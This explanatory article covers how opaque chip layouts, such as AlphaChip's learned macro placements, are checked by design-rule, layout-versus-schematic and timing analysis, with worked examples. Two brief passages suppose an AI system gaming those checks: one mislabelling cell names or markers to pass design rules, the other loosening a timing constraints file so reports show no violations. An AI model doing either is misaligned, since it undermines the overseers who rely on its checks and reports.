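# How chip layouts can be checked when no one can explain the placement

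## How a chip layout is made and where a learned placer fits in

A chip layout is the complete set of shapes, layer by layer, from which a factory makes the masks that print a computer chip. Engineers produce it with electronic design automation (EDA) software, because one block of a modern chip can hold millions of logic gates, too many to draw by hand. Before the layout goes to the factory, it must pass signoff, a set of checks on its shapes, timing and logic.

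Since 2020 Google has used a neural network for one step of chip layout, positioning the large memory blocks. The network outputs positions without reasons, so the result is an opaque design, meaning one whose maker, human or machine, cannot usefully explain why it has the form it does. Engineers can still test such a layout, because signoff tools check the finished shapes regardless of how they were produced. How much those tests can establish depends on what happens between the first idea of a chip and the finished layout.

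### From specification to tape-out

Designers start with a specification of what the chip must compute, how fast, and on how much power. They turn it into RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes what a digital chip computes on each clock tick without specifying the gates. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the wires that join them, but not their positions.

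The components differ greatly in size. A standard cell is a small pre-designed logic gate or register from a library. A register stores a value at one clock tick and holds it until the next. A macro is a large pre-designed component, usually a memory, which the tools place as one piece. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Google's placer, describes chip blocks with up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells each.

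Physical design determines where everything goes on the chip. In macro placement, a designer or a program chooses the position and orientation of each macro within a fixed outline. EDA tools then add the power grid, place the standard cells in the remaining space, and build the clock tree that carries the clock signal to every register. Then they route the remaining wires. Once the resulting layout passes signoff, the team releases it to the factory. Engineers call this release tape-out, a name from when they laid out masks by hand with black tape.

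Macro placement comes early and limits everything after it. The macros fix the open areas and channels that the cells and wires must share (Li, Wang and colleagues, *PlaceReasoner-Beta*, 2026). Their positions also determine whether there is room for the extra amplifying gates and larger gates that tools use to speed up slow signals (*Re2MaP*, 2025). Experienced designers have rules of thumb (macros near the edge, related macros together, pins facing the logic they serve), but mostly they try a placement, run the tools and look at the results. At Google a single evaluation could take up to 72 hours, and Mirhoseini and colleagues say the whole cycle takes months.

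### How AlphaChip places macros

Google built AlphaChip to try to shorten that cycle, and its open code is called Circuit Training. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. According to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), it was the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem.

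The program divides the block's outline into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns in Google's experiments and at most 128 by 128. It places the largest macros first, since a big one left until last may not fit. For each macro, a neural network called the policy takes in the netlist, the partial placement and the macro's features, and gives a probability for every grid cell. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above 60%. The program picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by these probabilities, and puts the macro's centre there.

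After the last macro is placed, a fast approximate method places the standard cells, which the program has already grouped from millions into a few thousand clusters. The method treats connections as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart. The policy gets a reward only after the cells are placed, and every earlier step earns zero. In Google's main experiments, the policy trained first on 20 other blocks and then for up to six hours on the new one.

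Ideally the reward would be the block's final power, performance and area (PPA), the usual measures of a layout's quality. Training needs tens of thousands of examples, though, and nobody can run the full tools on each. AlphaChip therefore minimises a proxy cost, a quickly computed score that stands in for the final PPA:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The reward is the negative of this number. *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, which the research institute TILOS wrote with feedback from Google engineers, explains how the open-source code calculates each term. For wirelength, the program finds the smallest upright rectangle around the pins each wire joins and adds the rectangle's width and height. It averages these sums over all the wires and divides the average by the width plus height of the whole block. For density, it calculates how full each grid cell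 is, averages the fullest tenth of the cells and halves the result. For congestion, it plots a rough route for every wire, adds up how much of each cell's wiring capacity the routes and macros use, and averages the highest 5% of the values.

Two placers can both minimise wirelength, congestion and density but give them rather different priorities, depending on the weights λ and γ. Mirhoseini and colleagues give 0.01 for both weights. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density in the open code, and Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both. For one placement of Ariane, an open-source processor that researchers use as a test case, TILOS lists a wirelength of 0.050, a density of 0.756 and a congestion of 0.985. With both weights at 0.5, wirelength makes up about 5% of the weighted total.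 With both at 0.01, it makes up about three quarters, assuming that the published method and the open code scale the terms alike, which is not certain.

No term in the formula measures delay or power. Mirhoseini and colleagues rely on wirelength's correlation with both, which is reasonable but incomplete. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* lists other influences on quality that a wirelength reward leaves out, including power delivery and the clear space around each macro.

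The learned placer outputs a file of coordinates. In Google's production flow, a short extra step then adjusted the macros' orientations, and a commercial tool placed the actual standard cells around them. An outside company did the detailed routing, the clock tree and the later optimisation. The final result can be used to judge the learned placer only if the macros stay fixed during cell placement. *See it to Place it* (2026) found that when a conventional placer could also move the macros, it rearranged them so drastically that the final figures no longer measured the original placement.

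An "AI-designed" layout here means one where a learned program chose the positions of up to a few hundred large objects and conventional tools did the rest. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip was used for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI accelerator chips, and 25 blocks of Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU.

### In what sense the placement is opaque

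Someone can know AlphaChip's procedure in detail and still not know why it placed a particular memory in the upper left corner. The policy used a very large number of learned weights to compute a set of probabilities over possible locations. The closest thing to a reason is that similar choices led to good scores in training.

Mirhoseini and colleagues observed after the fact that the policy tends to put macros on the same datapath (a chain of components that data passes through) close together, leaves enough room for the standard cells, and often arranges the macros in a ring around them. They hypothesize that macros on the same datapath have similar internal representations in the network and so end up in similar places. These observations describe tendencies, and nobody could work out from them what would go wrong if a particular macro moved two grid cells to the right.

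Older placers, which don't use neural networks, also produce placements without explaining them. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a placement, such as swapping two macros, shifting one to a neighbouring spot, or flipping one over. It keeps any change that lowers the score, and keeps a change that raises it with probability exp((old score − new score)/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls during the run. This rule is simpler than a neural network, but a macro's final position still results from a long series of random changes. RePlAce, a well-known academic analytical placer, instead models the components as electric charges that spread apart, and follows the slope of a formula that penalises crowding. An engineer could in principle retrace every step of either method, but would learn only that the score went down.

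Li and colleagues regard this as a defect and built their own system to try to fix it. A model that handles both text and images proposes macro positions under written placement principles, and separate checkers report in words what is wrong with a proposal. People can read and correct those principles, unlike AlphaChip's weights. It is less clear whether the principles explain the resulting coordinates. On one benchmark design, ariane81, the full system missed its clock target by 0.04 nanoseconds. A version without the layout images met the target, and so did a version without the package of placement rules and tool scripts. This is thin evidence because it comes from one design and the best of five runs for each version, but a good placement of ariane81 evidently did not depend on the written rules.

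### Three claims about a layout

Someone who calls a layout good could mean any of these:

1. The layout meets its stated requirements. Its shapes obey the factory's rules, every signal arrives in time, and the circuit still computes the intended logic.
2. The layout has a certain measured quality: so many watts, so many square micrometres, so many metres of wire.
3. The layout is better than the alternatives, or close to the best possible.

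A layout either meets a requirement or fails it, and the result always depends on the reference, meaning the description or rule set that the layout is checked against. A measurement gives a number but doesn't establish whether that number is good. Mirhoseini and colleagues make the same distinction when they class timing and congestion as constraints, and wirelength, power and area as metrics to optimise.

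Showing that one layout is better also requires other layouts to compare it with and a way to trade one measure against another. For one TPU block, the commercial tool estimated that AlphaChip's placement would use 3.59 watts and 51.29 metres of wire, while the human team's would use 3.74 watts and 51.12 metres. Which placement is better depends on how much extra wire someone decides a saved watt is worth. Neither can be compared with the best possible placement, because no one has a practical way to find it for a block of that size.

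Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the system's layouts as "superhuman", a claim of superiority that Cheng and colleagues, among others, contest. A clean signoff would not establish that claim. Even if the claim is false, that would not make the chips faulty, because a layout can lose every comparison with other layouts and still meet all of its requirements.

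### One small circuit, two placements

In an invented circuit small enough to check by hand, register A holds three bits, a, b and c. At each clock tick it sends them into gates that compute (a AND b) OR (a AND c), and register B stores the result at the next tick. The signal has roughly one clock period, 1.00 nanosecond (ns, a billionth of a second), to leave A, pass through the gates and settle at B. The RTL for this takes one line. The netlist has register A, two AND gates, an OR gate, register B and the wires between them, plus a nearby memory macro that serves another part of the block.

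In placement 1, the macro is off to one side and the wires run directly. In placement 2, it is between the OR gate and register B. The macro leaves no free wiring layer above it, so the wire from the gate to the register has to go around. The netlist and the positions of the gates and registers are the same in both placements, so a placer's output file would differ only in the macro's coordinates.

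The proxy cost is nearly the same for both placements. Suppose the OR gate's output and register B's input lie 60 micrometres apart on a horizontal line. The rectangle around those two pins is 60 micrometres wide and 0 high in either placement, so the wirelength term for this wire is 60 regardless of what lies between them. The congestion term might reflect the obstruction, but it averages over the worst grid cells of the whole block, and one blocked wire among millions would hardly change it. If the macro's own wires are shorter in placement 2, then placement 2 gets the better score. The detour and the delay it causes appear only once a router has drawn the actual wire.

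## Checking shapes and connections against the factory's rules and the schematic

Once the router has drawn every wire, each placement of the small circuit becomes a file of shapes that signoff tools can test. A design-rule check (DRC) tests the shapes against the factory's geometric rules. Layout versus schematic (LVS) extracts the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the intended netlist. *Fundamentals of Layout Design for Electronic Circuits* (Lienig and Scheible, 2020) calls DRC and LVS the most important verification tools in chip design.

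### The factory's rule file

A DRC tool reads the layout file and the factory's rule file. The layout is usually in GDSII or OASIS, standard formats that store polygons layer by layer. The rule file, which engineers call a rule deck, contains the rules as commands the tool can run.

According to Lienig and Scheible, engineers create a deck by first turning what they know about the manufacturing process into written rules with numbers, then programming those rules as commands. Either step can lose information, and the programming takes some interpretation. *DRC-Coder* (2024) uses a language model to write checking code. The text of one of its spacing rules gives little more than the label "S1A1 > 1", so the model has to determine from the factory's drawing which distance the label refers to.

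SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules* gives minimum dimensions for a 130-nanometre manufacturing process. On the first metal layer, a wire must be at least 140 nanometres (nm) wide, because a thinner one might print with a break in it. Two wires must be at least 140 nm apart, or they might print as one, and this minimum doubles next to very large areas of metal. Where a contact, a small vertical plug, joins the metal to the layer below, an enclosure rule requires the metal to extend at least 30 nm past the contact, so that the two still meet if the masks are slightly out of line.

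Density rules apply to whole regions. The factory polishes each layer flat before adding the next, and uneven density leads to surface defects, according to *Module 4*, Silicon Sprint AUC's tutorial on open-source signoff. In the copper version of the SkyWater process, the first metal layer may fill at most 77% of a window 50 micrometres across. The window moves 25 micrometres at a time, so a crowded patch split between two windows falls inside a third.

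Antenna rules guard against damage during manufacture. The factory builds a chip from the bottom up, so a wire on a low layer may for a time connect only to a transistor's gate, the terminal that switches the transistor. Charge collects on the wire and can damage the thin insulation under the gate, causing the insulation to fail immediately or later. The rules therefore limit the ratio of metal area to gate area on each layer.

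Suppose the limit is 400 and the gate has an area of 0.1 square micrometres. A wire 0.14 micrometres wide and 400 micrometres long has an area of 56 square micrometres, so the ratio is 560 and the wire fails. The designer can add a small diode to drain the charge, or add a short bridge on a higher layer, close to the gate, so that most of the metal stays disconnected from the gate until the factory builds that layer.

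Newer processes attach conditions to such rules. According to *CleanRoute* (2026), the required spacing can depend on how wide the wires are and how far they run side by side, but existing routers for analog circuits often reduce this to one number per layer. A router can also test some rules earlier than others. It can check spacing as it draws each segment, but may need the finished polygon to check a minimum-area rule. This helps explain why routed layouts still contain violations.

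### Two wires 36 nanometres apart

Suppose a rule requires at least 40 nm between wires. One horizontal wire runs from a height of 0 to 40 nm and the one above it from 76 to 116 nm, so they are 36 nm apart.

A tool can find the violation by adding half the required spacing, 20 nm, to every side of every shape. The top of the lower wire rises to 60 nm and the bottom of the upper wire drops to 56 nm, so the enlarged wires overlap in a strip 4 nm high. If the original gap had been 40 nm, they would only have touched. *Photonics design tool for advanced CMOS nodes* (2015) also enlarges a layer by half the minimum spacing, as a step in removing spacing violations automatically.

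The tool checks the other rules with similar operations. For a width rule, it can shrink every shape by just under half the minimum width and check which parts vanish. For an enclosure rule, it can enlarge each contact by the required margin and subtract the metal. Anything left over is a violation. For a density rule, it divides the metal's area in a window by the window's area. For an antenna rule, it adds up the areas of connected shapes. None of these operations requires information about what the circuit is for.

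The result is a list of violations. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models repair violations. Each entry the models received had the rule's name, a short description, the type of geometry and the coordinates. For the two wires, the obvious repair is to move the upper one up by 4 nm. But if a third wire was exactly 40 nm above it, that gap is now 36 nm and the next run will report a new violation.

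### From millions of violations to a clean result

Early runs on a new chip can report an enormous number of violations. *Transforming DRC Closure At Advanced Nodes*, a Semiconductor Engineering post sponsored by the tool vendor Siemens, describes a 3 nm design with more than 600 million violations from 3,400 checks, even though the team had limited the results per check. The figures are the vendor's, the customer is unnamed, and the post promotes software that sorts violations. Ferguson, also writing for Siemens, says in *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment* that a rule deck can contain up to "millions of checks". Perhaps "checks" means different things in the two texts, but neither explains the difference.

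If the 600 million figure is right, it comes to about 176,000 violations per check. Most are probably repeats of far fewer mistakes, since a fault inside a cell recurs wherever the cell does. Ferguson notes that one poorly placed cell can also cause many thousands of errors. He says a full run takes hours to days. Lienig and Scheible report that most companies want it done in under a day, because they will run it several times.

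Layout tools repair some violations automatically. Liu and colleagues tested this on five designs with Innovus, a commercial layout tool. Its built-in repair cut the violations from 34 to 22 in the design with the fewest and from 9,395 to 2,750 in the design with the most. They used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process rather than a real factory's, so the proportion repaired may be quite different on commercial chips. Engineers have to fix the remaining violations by moving or reshaping pieces of the layout, then run the check again.

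Designers don't fix every violation. They can instead grant a waiver, which accepts a particular violation in a particular place. A formal waiver records the reason and who approved it, normally including the factory. Lienig and Scheible give two reasons for leaving a violation alone. The rule may contain a bigger safety margin than the process needs, so the tool reports a "dummy error" that would do no harm. Recognising one takes experience and an exact understanding of the technology. Designers may also break a rule on purpose to get a faster or denser chip, accepting that more chips will be defective.

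A "clean" result may mean that the tool found no violations, or that every violation it found has a waiver. Someone relying on the result would need to see the list of waivers as well as the final count.

### Rebuilding the circuit from its shapes

A layout that satisfies every geometric rule can still contain the wrong circuit. To test for this, an LVS tool has to identify the components from the polygons. It uses an extraction file that defines how the layers connect, which combinations of shapes form a device, and which measurements determine the device's electrical properties.

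The tool first looks for devices. A transistor forms where a strip of polysilicon, the gate material, crosses an area of specially treated silicon, so the tool finds where the two layers overlap and measures the overlap to get the transistor's length and width. KLayout's *lvs overview*, part of the manual for an open-source layout tool, explains that this step can use almost all of the design rule check (DRC) functions.

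Next the tool traces the wires. It merges touching shapes on each metal layer, then joins shapes on different layers wherever a contact connects them. Each connected group becomes one net, a set of points that are electrically the same. Finally, the tool records which net touches each terminal of each device in the extracted netlist.

KLayout's *LVS Introduction* uses an inverter as its example, a circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The input connects to the gates of two transistors. A 1.5-micrometre-wide transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, and a 0.9-micrometre-wide one connects it to ground. According to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an extracted netlist has only internal identifiers for the nets. The tool restores names such as "OUT" when it compares the netlist with the schematic.

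Lienig and Scheible warn against looking up each gate in the cell library, even though this would be quicker than rebuilding it from polygons. They point out that an error in the library would then be in both netlists, so the comparison would not detect it.

The comparison treats each netlist as a graph. Devices and nets are points, and a line joins a net to a device wherever the net connects to one of the device's terminals. The netlists match if the tool can pair every point in one graph with a point in the other so that the lines, device types and device sizes all agree.

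KLayout's *LVS Compare* describes one way to find the pairs. The tool first pairs nets whose surroundings are unique. In the inverter, only the input touches both gates, so it has only one possible match, and the tool can then use that match to pair the output, supply and ground. Where several nets look alike, as in a clock tree, the tool tries one pairing and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another.

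### Swapping a and b

In the small circuit, register A feeds (a AND b) OR (a AND c). Suppose each bit of the register has its own cell. The wire from a's cell branches to both AND gates, while the wire from b's cell goes only to the first. Now suppose someone connects the branching wire to b's cell and the other wire to a's.

The layout still passes DRC because the wires are wide enough and far enough apart, and metal surrounds every contact. But the circuit now computes (b AND a) OR (b AND c). When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, it outputs 0 instead of the intended 1.

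LVS should fail, because the wire from b's cell now reaches two gates, while the netlist connects it to only one. But the register cells are all the same type, so the tool could pair the layout's b cell with the netlist's a cell, and everything after the register would match. The mismatch would then appear at the cells' inputs, provided that a and b come from different logic.

If a and b instead come straight from the block's outside pins, only the pin labels distinguish them. KLayout's manual describes LVS as "basically name-agnostic", meaning it uses names only to settle ambiguities, so this swap could pass unless an engineer switches on a separate check of the pin labels.

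Swapping a and b only at the inputs of the first AND gate doesn't change the logic, because a AND b equals b AND a. LVS can still report an error unless someone has declared the two inputs interchangeable. LVS compares connections, so you need another tool to prove that two differently connected circuits compute the same function.

The choice of reference netlist matters for the same reason. The Silicon Sprint tutorial runs LVS on an encryption block with about 135,000 cells, more than two-thirds of them fillers with no logic, and gets the result "Circuits match uniquely". The flow had already added buffers, which strengthen weak signals, to both the layout and the reference netlist. The match therefore shows that the wiring follows the updated netlist, but not that the update left the logic unchanged.

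Both placements of the small circuit from earlier would pass DRC and LVS if the router worked correctly. The detour around the macro in placement 2 makes one wire longer, but the wire still joins the same two pins, so it is the same net.

### Why the layout's maker cannot change the verdict

Design rule checking (DRC) takes a layout file, a rule deck and the tool's settings. Layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS) takes a layout file, an extraction file, a reference netlist and settings. Neither check uses information about who made the layout or why, so if an engineer and a learned placer produced identical files, the same tool with the same settings would return the same result for both.

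Liu and colleagues had nine language models and two human engineers repair rule violations, then checked the results with the same rule deck. They accepted or rejected each repair by the deck alone, without any explanation of it, though they weren't setting out to test this approach. The best model, Claude Opus 5, produced a clean layout in 95% of attempts on artificial cases and 55% on violations left over from real layout runs.

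They also checked 648 successful repairs by three of the models for accidental changes to the circuit, and found no altered connections or devices. That is reassuring about those repairs, but LVS is still needed, because most of them were small local edits and the audit compared each layout with its own earlier version rather than with an independent netlist.

The tools expect layout data to include transistors. At Sandia National Laboratories, Harris, Larson and colleagues used functions from KLayout and the commercial tool Calibre to compare layouts that came from microscope images. The images had yielded only metal layers, so the team had to extend the methods. A human-drawn file without transistors would have caused the same problem.

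Some rules depend on the cell names and marker layers in a layout file as well as its shapes, which creates a loophole. SkyWater's 30 nm enclosure rule drops to 5 nm inside six cells listed by name, so an ordinary cell with one of those names could get the looser limit. Designers need approval to use the marker for "core" areas, where different rules apply, but according to the rule list, DRC does not check that requirement.

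A program that could write names and markers might learn to pass the checks by mislabelling its work, and a person might do the same. AlphaChip cannot do this because it outputs only coordinates. If a system edits the layout file directly, someone would have to check the names and markers separately or lock them.

### Where the rules are too strict and where they are incomplete

Design rules summarize what a factory has learned about which shapes it can print reliably. The risk of a short circuit presumably rises gradually as wires get closer, but a spacing rule has to set a single limit. The two wires 36 nm apart might print correctly nearly every time. Factories set their limits cautiously because flagging a harmless violation wastes some space or an engineer's time, while missing a fault can ruin a whole production run.

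Lienig and Scheible's conclusion that manufacturability is "typically one hundred percent assured with a perfect DRC result" seems too strong. *Standard Cell Library Evaluation with Multiple lithography-compliant verification* (2018) reports running a second check, called DRC+, after the ordinary one for chips made by GlobalFoundries. DRC+ searches for particular patterns of shapes, which would be unnecessary if the ordinary rules caught every arrangement that prints badly.

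The SkyWater list also has gaps. It marks some rules as guidelines that DRC does not check, including those on electromigration, in which current gradually wears a wire away by moving its atoms. It recommends but does not require doubling the contacts between layers, so a layout with single contacts can pass. Chips have also failed in use after passing every signoff check.

Checking tools also make mistakes. Silicon Sprint runs DRC with two programs, KLayout and Magic, because each covers a different part of the rules. *OptiClear* (2026) found false violations in curved optical components that an optimisation program had designed. KLayout had simplified the outlines before measuring them, which changed some angles and distances, so the researchers had to measure the original shapes again. Such simplification could in principle hide a real violation, although *OptiClear* doesn't report a case.

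The checks give the same result for a given file whoever made it, but an unusual designer may produce shapes that the factory has never printed and the checking tool's programmers never expected. A clean result would then be weaker evidence that the chip can be made. This is the best reason to worry about where a layout came from, but it hardly applies to AlphaChip's layouts, because conventional tools draw the wires and the macros come ready-made. It applies much more to programs that invent the shapes themselves.

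## Checking that signals arrive in time

In placement 2 of the small circuit, the wire from the OR gate to register B goes around the macro. This detour passes both DRC and LVS but can still fail static timing analysis, which calculates, without simulating the circuit, whether every signal arrives in time.

Engineers run timing analysis at several stages of a design, but the tool has to estimate wire delays until the router has drawn the wires. In *TicTacBench*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents rewrite RTL to meet a clock target. Designs that appeared to meet the target before placement and routing often missed it afterwards.

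### What a register requires

A register copies its input at each clock tick. The input must be stable for a minimum period before the tick, called the setup time, and for a minimum period after it, called the hold time. If the input changes during either period, the register may store the wrong value.

For a signal travelling from register A to register B, this gives two inequalities:

setup: latest arrival at B ≤ clock period − setup time

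hold: earliest arrival at B ≥ hold time

Both arrival times are measured from the tick that releases the signal at A. The inequalities assume that each tick reaches A and B at the same moment, which is never quite true. If the tick reaches B slightly later, that difference, called skew, is added to the right-hand side of both inequalities. The signal then has more time to meet the setup requirement, but the earliest it may reach B is also later.

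When the hold inequality is met, a new value can't get through the logic so quickly that it overwrites the old one while B is still storing it. The inequality doesn't contain the clock period, so a chip that fails hold will fail at any clock speed, whereas one that fails setup may work with a slower clock.

### From shapes to delays

The open-source tool OpenSTA can read a netlist, a library of cell timings, a file of timing constraints and a file of "parasitics" (the resistance and capacitance of the wires), according to its documentation, Parallax Software's *Parallax Static Timing Analyzer*.

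An extraction tool calculates the parasitics from the layout. In Silicon Sprint AUC's tutorial, an extractor cut 27,332 nets in the encryption block into 161,601 segments. It worked out each segment's resistance from its layer, width and length, and added the resistance of every connection between layers. Capacitance is the charge a wire takes up for each volt, and the gate driving the wire has to supply or drain that charge before the voltage can change. A wire's capacitance depends on how close it is to its neighbours and to the silicon underneath.

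The timing tool looks up each gate's delay in the cell library's tables, which were made in advance by simulating each gate in detail. According to *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (Kim, 2026), a gate's delay depends on how quickly its input signal switches and how much capacitance the gate has to drive. The tool then adds the delay of the wire leading to the next gate.

*GAP-LA* (2025) calculates wire delays with the Elmore model, a common choice in academic work. The model multiplies the resistance of each segment by all the capacitance beyond it and adds up the products. Suppose the direct wire in placement 1 is one segment of 800 ohms with 50 femtofarads at its far end. Its delay is 800 ohms × 50 femtofarads, or 0.04 ns.

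If the detour in placement 2 is three times as long, it has three such segments. The first segment carries the current for all 150 femtofarads, the second for 100 and the third for 50. Their delays are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 ns, for a total of 0.24 ns, so tripling the wire's length multiplies its delay by six. A real tool would also find a longer delay for the OR gate, because the gate now drives more capacitance, but this example does not include that increase.

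### The two placements again

The tool treats the circuit as a graph and works forward from register A, adding the delay of each gate and wire. Where several signals meet at a gate, it keeps the latest arrival for the setup check and the earliest for the hold check. Suppose that in placement 1, one AND gate's signal reaches the OR gate at 0.47 ns and the other's at 0.51 ns. For the setup check, the tool takes 0.51 ns, adds 0.23 ns for the OR gate and 0.04 ns for the last wire, and gets a latest arrival of 0.78 ns at B.

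It then works backwards from B to find the latest time at which a signal may pass each point. In Kim's notation, slightly simplified, the whole calculation is:

arrival(v) = max over u of [arrival(u) + delay(u→v)]

required(v) = min over w of [required(w) − delay(v→w)]

slack(v) = required(v) − arrival(v)

Here u stands for any point that feeds v, and w for any point that v feeds. Slack is the time to spare, and a path with negative slack fails. With a clock period of 1.00 ns and a setup time of 0.05 ns, the required time at B is 0.95 ns.

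| Time in ns | Placement 1 | Placement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of register A | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gates | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wires | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Latest arrival at B | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Required time at B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slack | +0.17 | −0.03 |

Placement 2 fails by 0.03 ns. Both placements pass the hold check easily, because even the earliest signal in placement 1 takes 0.74 ns and hold times are usually a small fraction of that. Hold failures are more likely where one register feeds another with almost no logic between them.

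A real block has thousands of registers, so engineers summarise the result with two numbers. *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026) defines worst negative slack (WNS) as the largest setup violation, and total negative slack (TNS) as the sum of the negative slacks at all endpoints. If three registers have slacks of −0.03, −0.01 and +0.17 ns, the WNS is −0.03 ns and the TNS is −0.04 ns. One very late signal and a thousand slightly late ones can give the same TNS, but they probably need different repairs.

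The two placements had nearly the same proxy cost. The proxy cost relies on the correlation between wirelength and timing, which is weakest on the slowest paths, where it matters most. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that reducing total wirelength did not always improve timing, particularly on those paths.

The timing calculation doesn't depend on why the macro is in the way, or on whether a person or a program put it there. This also limits the timing report. It lists the delays along the failing path, so the 0.24 ns on the last wire stands out, but it doesn't mention the macro. *A Symbolic Execution Framework for Symbolic Timing Analysis of Digital Integrated Circuits* (2026) describes this inability to identify root causes as one of the method's deficiencies. The engineer has to look at the layout to find the obstruction, and can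 then move the macro without knowing why the placer put it there.

### One pass covers every path

A circuit can have far more paths than gates. If a signal passes through 30 stages in a row, each with two parallel routes, it can take more than a billion different paths. The tool needs only the delays of the 60 routes, because it keeps only the latest arrival time wherever two routes meet. In the simple model, dropping the earlier time doesn't affect the result, because both signals would face the same delays from that point on and the earlier one would still arrive first.

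This works only if the graph has no loops, because the tool would keep adding delay around a loop forever. But chips contain loops, since a register's output often feeds back to its own input through some logic. The usual remedy, described by Kim, is to cut the graph at the registers and treat each stretch of logic between them separately.

The tool also needs no test inputs. It assumes that a change could travel along any path, whatever the values of the other signals. A simulation would have to try every pair of old and new input values, because the delay depends on both. Logic with 64 one-bit inputs has 2^128 such pairs.

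Ignoring the values makes the result pessimistic. *Fine-grained Timing Analysis of Digital Integrated Circuits in Answer Set Programming* (Bertagnon, Dalpasso and colleagues, 2025) describes a small circuit whose longest path takes 12 time units. A change can travel along that path only if one control signal is 1 and another is 0. The first is c AND d and the second is c OR d, so whenever the first is 1, the second is 1 too. No change can therefore use the path, which engineers call a false path, and the circuit's real maximum delay is 10. A timing tool that ignores the values could reject a layout that would work.

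Finding the true maximum delay is computationally hard, so tools calculate an upper bound, which is faster. Discarding every path that seems unusable, however, can underestimate the delay. In another of Bertagnon and colleagues' circuits, a common test for usable paths gives a longest delay of 6, but for one change of inputs the output briefly flips to the wrong value and doesn't settle until 7. If the clock were set for a delay of 6, the circuit could store the wrong value.

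### Slow chips and fast chips

Chips made from the same masks don't all run at exactly the same speed, and each chip's speed changes with its voltage and temperature. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis at corners, which are extreme combinations of transistor speed, voltage, temperature and wire properties.

Silicon Sprint AUC checked the encryption block at nine corners with a clock period of 25 ns. With typical wires, slow transistors, 100 °C and 1.60 volts, the worst setup slack between registers was 1.47 ns. With fast transistors, −40 °C and 1.95 volts, it rose to 17.19 ns. Hold slack fell from 0.63 to 0.11 ns, because a new value may arrive too early on a fast chip. A layout therefore has to pass at both extremes.

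The block passed setup and hold at all nine corners, and the smallest hold slack was about 0.10 ns. The tutorial still recommends adding buffers to slow the tightest paths, since connecting the block to a larger chip could use up that margin. At the slowest corner, the report listed 15 pins where the signal took too long to switch; the worst took 2.11 ns, over the limit of 1.5 ns.

Commercial chips also have several modes, such as reading, writing and testing, and engineers run the analysis for each mode at each corner. According to *Timing Analysis Agent* (2025), a single report for an industrial design usually contains more than 16,000 paths.

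A corner treats every transistor on the chip as equally slow or equally fast, but manufacturing is slightly uneven, so transistors and wires differ from place to place on one chip. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025) calls this on-chip variation. Engineers usually allow for it by scaling the delays, which is called derating. If they add 5% to the signal's delay in placement 1, the latest arrival rises from 0.78 to about 0.82 ns and the slack falls from 0.17 to 0.13 ns.

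They may also assume that the clock reaches B a little early. If the clock signals for A and B share a stretch of wire, the tool would then treat that stretch as slow and fast at once. Industrial tools correct for this, a step Kim lists as common-path pessimism removal.

*GNN4REL* (2022) explains that adding one fixed allowance to the slowest path is not enough, because variation affects each path differently. For example, if variation can lengthen a 0.80 ns path by 0.02 ns and a 0.78 ns path by 0.06 ns, the second path looks safer but can end up slower. Statistical timing analysis handles such cases by replacing each fixed delay with a probability distribution, but it needs cell libraries that describe the variation.

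### The constraints file

The timing tool reads the chip's required speed from a constraints file, usually in SDC (Synopsys Design Constraints) format, because it cannot work this out from the layout. The file defines the clocks, specifies when signals arrive from outside the block and when they must leave it, and can set an extra margin for clock uncertainty. It is the reference for the timing check, as the rule deck is for DRC. If someone writes a clock period of 1.10 ns where the chip needs 1.00 ns, placement 2 passes with a slack of +0.07 ns.

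The file can also contain timing exceptions. A false-path exception makes the tool ignore a path, such as the 12-unit path in Bertagnon and colleagues' circuit. A multicycle exception allows a signal more than one clock period to arrive. If the rest of the chip used register B's value only at every second tick, a designer could allow two periods, and placement 2 would have a slack of +0.97 ns instead of −0.03 ns.

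Whether that exception is correct depends on how the chip uses register B, which can't be determined from the delays. If the chip needs a fresh value at every tick, the report will show no violations, but the chip will store wrong results.

A wrong exception in the file is more dangerous than a missing one, because it stops the tool from reporting a real failure. A missing exception produces a false alarm, and an engineer will probably notice the mistake while trying to repair the path. A missing clock falls somewhere in between, because timing reports can list endpoints that have no constraint, but someone has to read the list.

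The survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) describes LLM4SDC, a system that uses a language model to write constraints from a plain-language specification. Nearly all of its output had correct syntax, and it scored 0.93 for matching the intended meaning, but its accuracy on false paths was only 0.67. This is a small piece of evidence, but it fits the difficulty of choosing false paths correctly, which requires knowing what the circuit will never do.

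A target can also be too strict to be informative. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using a clock period of 0.1 ns, so short that every design failed. Its slack figures could still be used to rank designs, but the failures did not show whether any of them would work at a realistic speed.

An automated agent allowed to edit the file could loosen the constraints, so someone relying on its timing report would also have to check the exceptions.

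### Checking the power grid

Gates also switch more slowly when their supply voltage is lower. The metal power grid has resistance, so the voltage falls slightly between the chip's supply pins and each gate. A voltage-drop check calculates the voltage at every point in the grid by solving a system of linear equations, using the grid's resistances and an estimate of the current each cell draws.

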